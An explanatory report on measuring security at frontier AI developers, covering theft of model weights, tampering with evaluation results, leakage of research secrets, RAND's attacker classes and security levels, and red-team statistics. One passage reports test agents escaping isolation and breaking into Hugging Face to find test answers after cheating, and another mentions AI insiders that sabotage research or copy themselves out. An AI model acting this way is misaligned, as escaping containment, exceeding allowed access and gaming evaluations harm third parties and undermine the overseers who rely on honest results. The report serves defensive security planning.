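# Measuring security at a frontier AI developer: model weights, verification results and algorithmic secrets

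## What the three security problems are

A frontier AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. Besides the security problems of any large technology firm, it has three that come from the nature of its product. First, somebody may steal the trained model or the data behind it. Second, somebody may tamper with the results of the tests that the company or a government uses to learn what the model can do. Third, the unpublished research ideas that make the model good may leak.

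A single intruder with enough access could carry out all three attacks, and restricting access helps against all of them. But the attacks differ enormously in how much information the intruder has to move or change, and a defence that works well against one can be nearly useless against another.

### The assets and where they sit

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Running the model means putting text through a very long calculation with those numbers, so anyone with the file and enough computers can run it too. The US research organisation RAND (2024) argued for protecting this file in its report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The weights are the product of everything expensive about developing a model: the computing power (one estimate put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million), the data and the research. A thief avoids those expenses and gets the model without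 the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The thief still needs computers to run it, which cost little by comparison, and the architecture, meaning the layout of the calculation that uses the weights. RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, whose weights had already leaked irretrievably, and pointed to press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral.

Copies of the weights are stored on the servers that train the model and on those that run it for customers, and these servers usually have some connection to the internet. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defence against the most capable states, would instead confine the most sensitive weights to "weight enclaves". Each enclave is a sealed-off group of machines inside one building, within a network that has no outside connection.

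Training datasets are the text, images and other material from which a model learns. They can be larger than the weights; GPT-4's was rumoured to exceed ten terabytes. Developers scrape much of this material from public websites or buy it from data brokers, so they never had exclusive control of it. The private part is a better target. It includes most of the data for post-training, in which a developer refines a model after the main training run.

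A verification result is the recorded outcome of a check on which someone relies. The check might be a test of whether the model can help to build a weapon, a safety evaluation, an outside audit, or proof of how the developer trained the model. The record can be as simple as a line in a log, a row in a database or a sentence in a report to management, but people base decisions on it. Several developers have published policies that tie their safeguards to test results, so a finding of "no dangerous capability" can let a developer release a model with lighter protection. Governments may also come to rely on such records. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* considers an agreement between rival states under which an AI system might have to pass a standard set of evaluations before anyone could deploy it.

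Algorithmic secrets are unpublished techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to RAND's report on weights, calls them "algorithmic insights" and includes ideas from every stage of development, such as a new architecture, a way of cleaning data, a post-training method or a trick for running the finished model faster. One of its examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who stole that technique before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained from then on. Algorithmic secrets are spread across code, design documents, chat messages, slides and the memories of the people who work with them.

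### Who is after them

Criminals could use a stolen model or sell it. A training recipe is less useful to them because using it takes computers, data and engineers, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief without these can sell the recipe to someone who has them. Competitors and some states have these resources. Thiergart and colleagues expect states to become more interested as models begin to automate AI research. A state might want the capability for itself or want to stop a rival from getting it, and the second aim makes sabotage as attractive as theft.

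Insiders already have much of the information an outsider would have to break in to get. Some sell it or take it to a better-paid job, and others reveal it by talking too much.

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own by operating computers, are the newest entry on the list. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, largely in search of answers to the test, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts. No human had told them to. Thiergart and colleagues class an AI that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the building as a distinct form of insider threat, but their draft has no measures specific to it yet. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked industry leaders, officials and other experts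 what the field should work on. Studying how AI systems might attack the infrastructure that hosts them came fifth for cost-effectiveness. (Some of the authors work for firms that sell AI security services.)

The developer is also a suspect when the asset is verification results. A company that wants to release its model has a reason to prefer a passing result, and a government that has signed a treaty may have a reason to help it cheat. Cankaya assumes that the inspected party may forge evidence and that the inspectors may use their access to steal weights, code and training data. Which party is the attacker and which is the defender can therefore depend on the asset, and a check meant to catch tampering can also create an opportunity for theft.

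### Confidentiality and integrity

In information security, confidentiality means that information stays away from people who should not have it, and integrity means that nobody has altered it without authority. Theft of weights and leakage of secrets break confidentiality. The developer still has its own unchanged copy and may never notice that someone else has one. Tampering breaks integrity, and it can succeed without any data leaving the developer's systems.

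Banerjee, who works on AI policy at the think tank IAPS, concludes that a developer could protect its weights perfectly from theft and still not know whether someone had tampered with its model or data. He adds that nobody has done for integrity what RAND did for the confidentiality of weights. He is mostly concerned with altered models, such as one that writes insecure code because its training data was poisoned, whereas the second problem in this report is altered results.

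The standard vocabulary has a third term, availability, which means that systems work when people need them. It matters to any business, and Thiergart and colleagues list it among their objectives, but it can be set aside here. An outage costs money, but the developer finds out about it quickly, and it does not give anyone a model, a research idea or a false test result.

Published work divides these security problems in different ways. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series Situational Awareness names two key assets, weights and algorithmic secrets. RAND has published a report on each, and both largely leave out integrity. The division used here, into theft, tampering and leakage, is meant to make measurement easier, and someone with a different purpose might well divide the problems differently.

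### How much an attacker has to move or change

Rough arithmetic shows why it is convenient. Large weight files are terabytes in size, and in a common format that uses two bytes per weight, one terabyte holds 500 billion weights. For comparison, at one byte per character, a line of code is about 40 bytes and a page of text is about 3,000 bytes.

| Target | Rough size | How many would fit in a terabyte |
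|---|---|---|
| A large weight file | 1 terabyte | 1 |
| A training program of 50,000 lines | 2 megabytes | 500,000 |
| A five-page description of a technique | 15 kilobytes | about 67 million |
| One verdict of pass or fail | 1 bit | 8 trillion |

RAND's working assumption was that the large size of frontier models helps the defender by making unauthorised copying of the weights easier to monitor or prevent. Algorithmic secrets lack this protection. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to convey some of them, and the most valuable ideas are not reliably the largest. For example, the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, is conceptually compact.

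The table shows how little protection the defender gets from the volume of data alone. A verdict gets none, so any difficulty in changing it has to come from other safeguards. The bottom row is the most likely to mislead, because a small target is not always an easy one. Changing one bit in an unprotected spreadsheet is trivial, but changing it when three other parties hold copies of the record, or when an auditor can run the test again, may be harder than stealing the weights.

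A single overall security score can hide how well each asset is protected. RAND grades defences from level 1 to level 5, with one scale for weights and another for secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a company that aims for level 4 on its weights and stays at level 2 on its secrets because it thinks the weights are the more likely target. That could be a sensible choice. But averaging the two gives level 3, which understates the protection of the weights, overstates the protection of the secrets, and doesn't show whether an employee could edit a test result. Reporting the lower figure would be safer, but a reader still wouldn't know which asset it described.

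The choice of threat also affects how the building is constructed. Thiergart and colleagues base their building requirements on the US government's rules for rooms that hold classified information. Which rules apply depends on whether the developer is worried only about theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or also about sabotage and theft of research ideas.

A single score would be easier for a board of directors to understand, and the scales do overlap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that protecting secrets requires suitable weight security first, and then further measures. But a developer can protect its weights without protecting its secrets. A cap on how many bytes leave a data centre is a strong defence for a terabyte file of weights, but it does not stop an engineer from revealing a secret at a party.

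### Three awkward cases

Source code that embodies an unpublished technique is an algorithmic secret under the definition by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, which covers practical implementations as well as ideas. The method for cleaning a dataset is also an algorithmic secret, though the raw dataset is not. RAND's earlier report mentions source code separately from the architecture and the training data, and leaves all three out of scope. The 50,000-line program in the table would fit in an email attachment, so a developer that grouped it with the datasets might rely on traffic limits that are designed to stop terabytes and would miss it. Code theft is a real threat, and Situational Awareness cites the arrest of a Chinese national accused of stealing AI code from Google.

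The three classes group attacks, so one file can be exposed to more than one class. For example, copying the program that grades a safety test may leak an algorithmic secret, and altering that program tampers with the test result.

RAND notes that a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of stolen weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that access to weights can expose some of the techniques used to produce them. Taking the whole file is still theft of weights, because the attacker has to move the whole file. But the damage includes the loss of secrets as well as the model, and a developer that counted only the model would underestimate it. Someone who has learned only the architecture still needs the data and the computing power to produce the weights. A list of the tables of numbers in a weight file, with their dimensions, might fill a few pages and reveal much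 of the design. If only that list gets out, the loss is a leaked secret, and a defence that watches for large transfers will miss it.

The last case is a stolen answer key. Taking the key is a breach of confidentiality, though it involves very little data. The theft also counts as tampering once someone trains a model on the answers or an agent looks them up during the test. Tampering means changing a result, or something that goes into it, so that the result no longer matches what the agreed check would have found, and here the score reflects access to the key instead of ability. The OpenAI incident comes close to an example. OpenAI found that most of the agents had already obtained correct answers by cheating, and that its marking program did not check how they got them, so their further effort at Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

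The distinction matters because the remedies are very different. A developer cannot undo the theft of a weight file. If it learns of a stolen answer key before anyone acts on the score, it can throw out the result, write new questions and run the test again.

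## Measures of success and measures of difficulty

A developer can ask how likely an attack on its weights, test results or research ideas is to fail, and what resources the attacker would need. Many security reports cover neither question. They describe the security team's activity, such as how many controls it has installed and how many staff it has trained.

### Definitions

A measure of success describes how well the defender has done. Its general form is the probability that a specified class of attacker fails to cause a specified event within a specified time. For theft, the event might be that a complete copy of the weights leaves the developer's control. For tampering, it might be that someone acts on a verdict that the agreed check would not have produced, and for leakage, that a rival learns a particular technique. A figure of 95% means little without these details, since it could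 refer to an amateur over a week or a foreign intelligence service over a decade.

The probability assumes that the attacker tries. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a state will mount a serious operation in the next two years, and an 80% chance that the operation would fail. The chance that this state steals the weights is then 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. If relations between the countries improve and the chance of an attempt drops to 10%, the chance of theft drops to 2%, even though the defences are the same. A government assessing the risk of theft needs the combined figure, but only the 80% failure rate describes the defence.

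A measure of difficulty describes what an attack requires in money, time, people or bytes moved. One example is the "cost to break", which Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, defined as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in a system. The definition uses the lowest cost because attackers look for the cheapest way in. Schechter borrowed the idea from cryptographers, who judge a code by what it would cost to break with the cheapest equipment and the best known method. A system that nobody can break for less than $1,000 might be strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants money, as long as the thief can't reuse the attack on ten victims.

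Specifying an attacker's budget turns a measure of difficulty into a measure of success. Suppose a developer thinks the cheapest way to steal its weights would cost between $10 million and $10 billion, with each tenfold step in that range equally likely. An attacker with $1 billion can afford the theft in two of the three steps and so fails with probability one-third. An attacker with $100 million fails with probability two-thirds. If new defences make every route ten times as expensive, the richer attacker's chance of failure rises to two-thirds and the poorer one can no longer afford the theft.

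That example treats money as the only resource an attacker needs. *Cost of Attack*, a slide from a USENIX computing talk, also lists special knowledge, access, time before the defender reacts, and indifference to being caught, and points out that having plenty of one reduces the need for the others. An employee with the right password, for example, needs very little money. A price for an attack is therefore incomplete without a statement of what the attacker already has.

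Counts of activity measure neither success nor difficulty. The *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, calls them implementation measures and gives the percentage of systems with an approved security plan as an example. It separates them from measures of effectiveness, which show whether controls achieve their purpose. The guide advises organisations never to drop the counts entirely, because they record what exists. That seems right, since a developer that doesn't know which servers have a control can hardly find out whether the control works. The guide also declines to call a grade such as "level 3" a measurement, because the 3 stands for a set of qualities and not a quantity. By that standard, RAND's security levels are labels, and averaging them doesn't produce a measurement.

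A security team could truthfully report that it had trained thousands of people even if the training had little effect. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed an eight-month randomised trial in which a large Californian healthcare organisation sent ten fake phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees. A phishing email tries to trick the reader into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. There was no significant relationship between recently completing the mandatory annual training and clicking. Training shown to people when they clicked cut the average failure rate by only 2%, perhaps because more than half of those sessions ended within ten seconds.

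Governments do the same thing. According to the Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs*, the implementation plan for the 2023 US cybersecurity strategy measured progress by whether agencies had enacted the proposed policies and had a budget for them. When government auditors complained that the strategy had no outcome measures, the office responsible replied that such measures "do not currently exist in the cybersecurity field in general".

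### A two-year target for theft

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has nevertheless stated a target for weight security that has all the parts of a success measure. By "state-proof" security he means that even a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would have an 80 to 90% chance of failing over two years. He considers this roughly equivalent to SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels.

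The target allows a 10 to 20% chance of theft over the two years. If the chance in each year is a constant *q*, then (1 − *q*)², the chance of two years without a theft, is between 0.8 and 0.9, so *q* is about 5 to 11%. At those rates the chance of at least one theft in five years would be 23 to 43%, so a developer that met the target would still be taking a large risk with a model that stayed valuable for that long. The target covers only one attacker. If two states each made such an effort independently, the chance that at least one succeeded within two years would be 19 to 36%.

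The constant rate is a simplifying assumption. An operation that takes years to prepare is less likely to succeed in its first month than in its twentieth, and a developer that replaces its hardware or staff may suddenly change the odds. Anyone who quotes the yearly figure should say that it is derived from a two-year figure.

A commenter in the same online discussion who had worked in formal security objected to the target, arguing that if the theft were one of the Chinese state's top three priorities overall, alongside its own survival, no defence short of not creating the model would give 80% protection for two years. Greenblatt replied that he had meant one of the state's three highest-priority cyberattacks that year. He cited RAND's description of its top class of attack operation, which has the equivalent of about 1,000 experts, years of work and a budget of up to $1 billion. The commenter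 accepted the correction but still thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to protect a file in use against such an operation for two years.

The objection depends largely on the weights being "in use". A developer could lock an unused file in a vault, but weights that earn money have to be loaded on machines that answer requests all day. The commenter also thought that RAND had left out many standard spying techniques, and that companies would refuse the strictest measures, adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. This last complaint, about what companies will agree to, could be correct even if the target is technically achievable.

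Part of the disagreement disappeared once Greenblatt said which attacker he meant, which is a good reason to name the attacker at the start. The rest is a difference between two forecasts, and neither side offered data for its own. It is hard to see what data they could have offered.

### Why a clean record is weak evidence

Known thefts of frontier weights are rare, and there are few developers to observe. A developer at the better end of Greenblatt's range would go five years without a theft 77% of the time, and one at the worse end 57% of the time, so a five-year record without a theft doesn't do much to distinguish the two. Researchers who study common crimes can make up for low rates with large samples, but there are too few frontier developers to do the same. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, gives the example of an attack that hits one user in a million each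 year. To show that a countermeasure works, someone would probably have to observe millions of users for several years.

Some thefts also go unnoticed. The Atlantic Council lists silent failures and underreporting among the reasons why data on the harm from cyberattacks is so poor. If a developer at the worse end of Greenblatt's range noticed only half of its thefts, it would record about as many as a developer at the better end that noticed all of them. A company that improves its monitoring will also find more intrusions, so counting incidents can make it look less secure than before.

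A test that ignores how attackers adapt can also make defences look much better than they are. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) discusses an evaluation of Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme of basic controls. The evaluators invented four firms and drew 200 known software vulnerabilities at random, of which 137 could have affected the firms. The scheme's controls wholly or partly blocked 98.5% of those, but that leaves about two, and an attacker may need only one. Real attackers also concentrate on the small share of vulnerabilities that give them the most access for the least effort, rather than choosing at random. Only about 5% of all vulnerabilities are ever used in a real attack.

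Woods and Böhme show in *SoK: Quantifying cyber risk* that simple statistics comparing firms can also make higher security spending look harmful, because firms that spend more have more break-ins. An obvious explanation is that firms with more to steal attract more attackers and buy more protection. When researchers allow for threat and exposure, indicators of good security help explain which firms suffer break-ins. A frontier developer is likely to spend most on security when its models are most worth stealing, so a chart of its spending against its incidents would be nearly useless for judging whether the spending works.

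### Claims that no observation can refute

Herley's main argument would hold even if breaches were common and everyone noticed them. A break-in shows that a system was insecure, but no observation shows that a system is secure, because the break-in may not have happened yet. He concludes that nobody can refute the claim that some control is necessary for security, since that would require showing that a system without the control is secure. Herley had used a password of six lower-case letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that does not refute the advice to use a longer one, because somebody might guess it tomorrow.

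The claim that a control is sufficient is different, because one successful attack refutes it.

As a result, lists of security measures grow and rarely shrink. A newly discovered attack is a reason to add a control, but no possible experience could justify removing one, and the evidence doesn't show which controls matter most. A long enough list can become impossible to follow. Herley cites a calculation that a person who followed the advice to use a different strong password for each of 100 accounts would have to remember 4,525 random bits, equivalent to memorising the first 1,362 digits of π. Greenblatt's critic recalled often telling people that some measure X was the only way to get the assurance they wanted. That may have been true every time, but by Herley's argument nothing that happened afterwards could have shown it to be false.

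Mathematical proofs of security have the same problem, because they all start from assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do. A successful attack will reveal that the defender wrongly assumed an attacker could not do something, but no observation will reveal that the defender paid for protection against something an attacker cannot do. Herley and van Oorschot add, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, that a proof about a mathematical system guarantees something about a real one only if the connection between the two is equally rigorous, and that in practice this connection has repeatedly failed.

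Herley recommends stating the conditions under which a control should make a visible difference, so that the absence of a difference counts against it. The conditions have to be definite, and the prediction needs a time limit. "A sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because after any failed attack a believer can say that the attacker was not motivated enough.

Greenblatt's target meets both requirements, since it has a budget and a period. It is still harder to refute than Herley would like, because it is a probability. A developer that meets the target still has a 10 to 20% chance of a theft within two years, so one theft is strong evidence that the developer missed the target, but not proof. Someone who thought the true two-year risk was equally likely to be 10% or 50% should, after a theft, consider the higher figure five times as likely as the lower. After two years known to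 be free of theft, the same person should consider the lower figure only 1.8 times as likely as the higher (0.9 divided by 0.5). Herley's asymmetry still holds in a weaker form, since a clean record is some evidence, but in a case like this much weaker evidence than a theft.

### What field data can settle

In *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis*, Verendel (2009) surveyed much of the work on quantifying security published between 1981 and 2008 and found the validity of most methods "strikingly unclear". Researchers had borrowed techniques from economics and the study of machine reliability without showing that the results held for systems in operation. A reply on Adam Shostack's blog, *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, objected that the hypothesis Verendel criticized was too broad. It argued that many aspects of a person's health are useful to measure, even though nobody would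 claim that a number can correctly represent the person's health.

Later work supports the reply, at least for ordinary companies and common attacks. Woods and Seymour collected 18 studies that compared organisations' security controls with what later happened to those organisations. Many used insurance claims, which by definition involve an actual loss. The strongest predictor of trouble was the attack surface, meaning everything an outsider can reach and try to exploit. In one study, organisations that hardened their systems, for instance by switching off features they did not need, were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. The second strongest predictor was how quickly firms installed security updates.

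Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password, cut the risk of compromise by 99% in a study of individual Microsoft accounts but came last among eleven controls in a study of whole organisations. Woods and Seymour suggest that firms may apply it unevenly, or that large organisations may face attackers with the resources to get around it. They conclude that how a firm implements a control matters more than whether it can report having it.

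None of this transfers directly to a state trying to steal a frontier model. Insurers have many claims from ransomware and email fraud, but no comparable record for stolen weights. The alternative is to build an estimate from parts. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, which models the harm attackers could do with AI, splits cyber risk into scenarios, each with a class of attacker on RAND's scale, a type of target and a method of attack. It then estimates how often attackers attempt each scenario, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm would follow. A developer could apply the same procedure to its own weights. The result would depend heavily on judgment, but critics could identify the specific judgments they disagree with.

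### What ten failed break-ins would show

A developer that can't wait for real attacks can hire a red team, a group that attacks the company as a real intruder would. Suppose the red team tries ten times to steal the weights and fails each time.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the usual 95% upper bound, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 26% for ten attempts. So ten failures in a row don't by themselves rule out a defence that fails against one attempt in four. The true success rate may be far lower, since 26% is an upper bound and not a best guess.

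| Attempts, all of which failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

To support Greenblatt's target in this way, a developer would need 14 to 29 failed attempts in a row, each a two-year operation of the kind he describes. At up to $1 billion each, the tests could cost $14 billion to $29 billion. If the developer waited for real attacks instead of testing, by the same formula it would need 27 years without a theft to establish a yearly theft rate of 11%, or 57 years to establish a rate of 5%, even under constant attack and with perfect detection.

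The bound also applies to a single attempt, while a real attacker can try again. If each attempt had a 26% chance of success, an attacker who made three independent attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are also not independent, because one team brings the same skills and blind spots to all ten. If the team never thinks of approaching the cleaning contractor, ten failures provide no more evidence about that route than one would. If all ten attempts repeat a single idea, the developer has only one observation, and the bound is 95%. Hiring several teams that do not talk to each other helps, though they may well have trained in the same places and bought the same tools.

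Red teams also aren't a sample of real attackers. They work under a contract, usually for weeks, so they can't spend three years getting an agent hired, and they can't lawfully threaten an engineer's family. *Cost of Attack* describes an outside auditor's test in which the attackers found a company's modem numbers, entered its network through remote-access software and learned about the passwords on its servers before setting off alarms and running out of time. A spy might have stopped there too, but an attacker who didn't mind being caught could have taken whatever was within reach.

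A successful test is much easier to interpret. If a red team reaches the weights for $200,000, the cost to break was no more than $200,000 for anyone with the same starting knowledge and access, even if the team was unrepresentative. Schechter proposed using rewards to set limits on this cost. A buyer who pays an outsider for a working attack learns an upper limit. A company that offers a fixed reward for every flaw in its own product, and fixes each one until the reports stop, can claim that breaking the product costs at least as much as the reward.

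Only the upper limit carries over well to a frontier developer. The lower limit holds only if anyone who could find a flaw for less than the reward would rather sell it than use it, and an intelligence service has little interest in a bounty. A developer also can't reasonably invite the public to try bribing its staff. Difficulty figures go out of date too. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, writes that AI models are very effective at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and that the situation currently favours attackers. A price that was accurate before the latest models came out may now be much too high, even if the developer has changed nothing.

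### Tests for a good measure

The developer should state the measure before it knows the result. If a red team reaches the server holding the weights but is locked out before it copies anything, the security team can call the test a success because no weights were taken, and its critics can call it a failure because the red team got so far. Both readings are reasonable, so someone has to choose between them in advance and set the threshold for a bad result. NIST's template for documenting a measure has fields for the formula, the target, the data source and how often to collect the data.

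A measure also needs to specify the attacker and the period it covers. Woods and Seymour cite a study of Google accounts in which a login check on the user's own device prevented 94% of attacks that relied on phishing but 76% of targeted attacks. Quoting either figure without specifying the attacker would mislead some readers.

A measure of security should change when security changes. One way to test this is to deliberately weaken a defence in a copy of the system that holds nothing valuable, and see whether the measure gets worse. The percentage of staff who have completed a course would not change, and a count of years without a known theft might take a decade to respond. The measure should also stay the same when security has not changed. If two competent assessors examine the same system and one reports a 5% risk and the other 15%, then a fall from 15% to 5% the following year may mean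 only that the developer changed assessors.

The hardest requirement to meet is that nobody should be able to improve the figure without improving security. In the trial that Ho and colleagues analysed, the share of people who clicked on a simulated phishing email ranged from 1 or 2% for a dull email to more than 30% for a tempting one, a far larger difference than any training produced. A manager who wanted to show progress could send duller emails each quarter. To prevent this, Ho and colleagues insist on a control group that gets the same emails and no training. Red-team results have the same weakness, since a developer can hire a weaker team or give it less time.

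Greenblatt's target is also vulnerable here. It specifies an attacker and a period, but someone has to judge the probability, and the easiest way to raise it is to ask a more optimistic expert. NIST advises that, where possible, the person who collects the data for a measure should not be the person who owns it. For a frontier developer, that probably means getting the estimate from people whose bonuses and next contracts do not depend on the answer.

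## Attacker classes and security levels

People who work on frontier AI often describe attackers using a scheme from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. It sorts attacks into five classes by the resources behind them, and defines five security levels by the class of attack each level should stop. Greenblatt's two-year target uses the highest attack class and the highest security level.

### Five classes of attack

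RAND calls the attacker classes operational capacities and numbers them OC1 to OC5. Each class describes an operation rather than the organisation running it, so one intelligence agency can run OC4 operations against many companies and an OC5 operation against the company it cares about most.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
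| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4, standard operations by leading institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
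| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The names in the first column are only examples. Where a name and a definition disagree, the definition counts.

The last column may matter more than the budgets people tend to quote. Ten million dollars shared among 100 people for a year is $100,000 each, which would barely cover specialists' salaries in the United States and leave nothing for equipment. The figure makes more sense if the state already owns most of what the operation needs. RAND gives a similar warning about putting a price on attacks. A way of taking over a computer through the Chrome browser might cost an estimated $500,000 to buy or develop, but an agency that developed one for an earlier operation can reuse it for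 very little. A state can therefore pay almost nothing for a route into a developer that would be expensive for a criminal gang.

OC3 includes both criminal syndicates and insiders. A senior researcher with a grudge has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate, but can already reach systems that the syndicate would need months to get into. RAND groups them together because defending against either takes about the same investment, although the measures only partly overlap. A developer that claims to be secure against OC3 is claiming to be secure against both, and an assessor would do well to check the two separately.

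The classes also differ in how often attacks happen. RAND estimates that each of the top states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a few OC5 operations. A developer is therefore likely to face more attempts at OC4, and its chance of stopping all of them is lower than its chance of stopping any one.

### How the experts scored the attacks

RAND then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing passwords and other credentials, undermining the access-control system, and going around it. The others are attacks specific to AI, indirect access such as eavesdropping, physical intrusion, the supply chain, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. RAND included an attack if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the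 attack was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and six were national security officials. The experts rated on a scale of 1 to 5 how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, 2 means 20 to 40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%.

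| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Digital access to a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

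A score of 5 means that the attack would probably bring the attacker closer to the weights, not that the attacker has an 80% chance of stealing them. The scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with only the most common protections, although for an attack on a specific defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumes that the victim has that defence. If a theft took three independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, all three would succeed about half the time, but an attacker who fails at one step can often try another way.

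The scores are also less precise than they look. Most experts commented on a minority of the attacks, and some gave ranges or only remarks, so each number is RAND's estimate of the central opinion, not an average. RAND overruled experts when known cases contradicted them, for example when an expert called an attack infeasible but similar attackers had carried it out several times. Because of the asymmetry that Herley describes, such corrections can raise a low score but will rarely lower a high one.

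The experts' opinions varied little on ordinary hacking but a great deal on physical intrusion, supply chains and human intelligence. They also agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. The scores are therefore least reliable for states, the attackers that most worry people who want to protect frontier models.

### Five levels of defence

Each security level takes its definition from the attacker of the same number. RAND then gives a benchmark for each level, a list of controls that it estimates to be the minimum for reaching the goal. Each list includes everything in the lists below it. (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same five attacker classes for their separate scale for algorithmic secrets.)

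| Level | Definition: a system that... | Some of what the benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "can likely thwart amateur attempts" | Multi-factor authentication, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts" | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews, rewards for reported flaws |
| SL3 | "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" | Software interfaces that make weights hard to copy, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
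| SL4 | "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" | Isolated storage for weights, limits enforced by hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" | A completely isolated network, formal verification of key hardware, eight independent layers |

RAND built the lists mainly by placing each control in the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 on the attack that the control is meant to stop. It then adjusted the lists in several rounds with the experts. Eight attacks score 1 for the first three classes and more than 1 for OC4, so a company that had prepared only for criminals might have no defence against them.

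Under the rule, a chance of up to 20% counts as negligible. Nine attacks score 1 for OC3. If each had a 5% chance of working, and the chances were independent, at least one would work 37% of the time. Some of the nine must be far below 5%, since a crime syndicate won't send in an army, and succeeding at one step does not complete a theft. But small risks add up, and the rule doesn't account for this because it scores each attack separately.

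The same arithmetic favours the defender when RAND doubles the number of independent layers. If each layer stopped half of the attackers who reached it, two layers would let through 25%, four about 6%, and eight about 0.4%. The benefit depends on the layers being independent. If one administrator's account could switch off four of the eight layers, anyone who took over that account would face only the other four.

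RAND defines SL5 more weakly than the other levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" stop the attacker, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart most top-priority operations, and a plausible claim may be false. RAND attaches no probability to SL5. Greenblatt's figure of 80 to 90% is his own, demanding reading of it. Thiergart and colleagues use slightly stronger wording. Their SL5 system "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations, which drops both "be claimed to" and "most".

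RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Its experts largely agreed about what belonged in SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 list was enough to stop anybody, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others thought such a large reduction was unnecessary or unworkable. The experts found it easier to agree on which measures to include than on which contribute most to security.

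### How a developer can complete the list and still lose the weights

A security level classifies how hard a company is to attack, based on a list of controls and experts' judgment that those controls are roughly sufficient. RAND did not measure how often companies with the SL3 controls resist OC3 attackers, and it says that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. "We are at SL3" can therefore mean either that a company has the listed controls or that it would probably stop an OC3 attacker. The second claim matters more but is much harder to check.

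A developer can put every SL3 control in place around the servers that hold its weights, pass an audit of those servers, and still have a poorly protected copy elsewhere. For example, an engineer may have copied the weights to a test cluster to investigate a fault and forgotten to delete them. If that cluster has weaker passwords and nobody watches its logs, an attacker who finds it can try to steal the weights without facing the SL3 controls. The SL2 list already includes monitoring of copies, but the monitoring covers only the machines that the security team knows about. RAND makes the same point about extra copies in general, and gives them the top score of 5 for both classes of state attacker.

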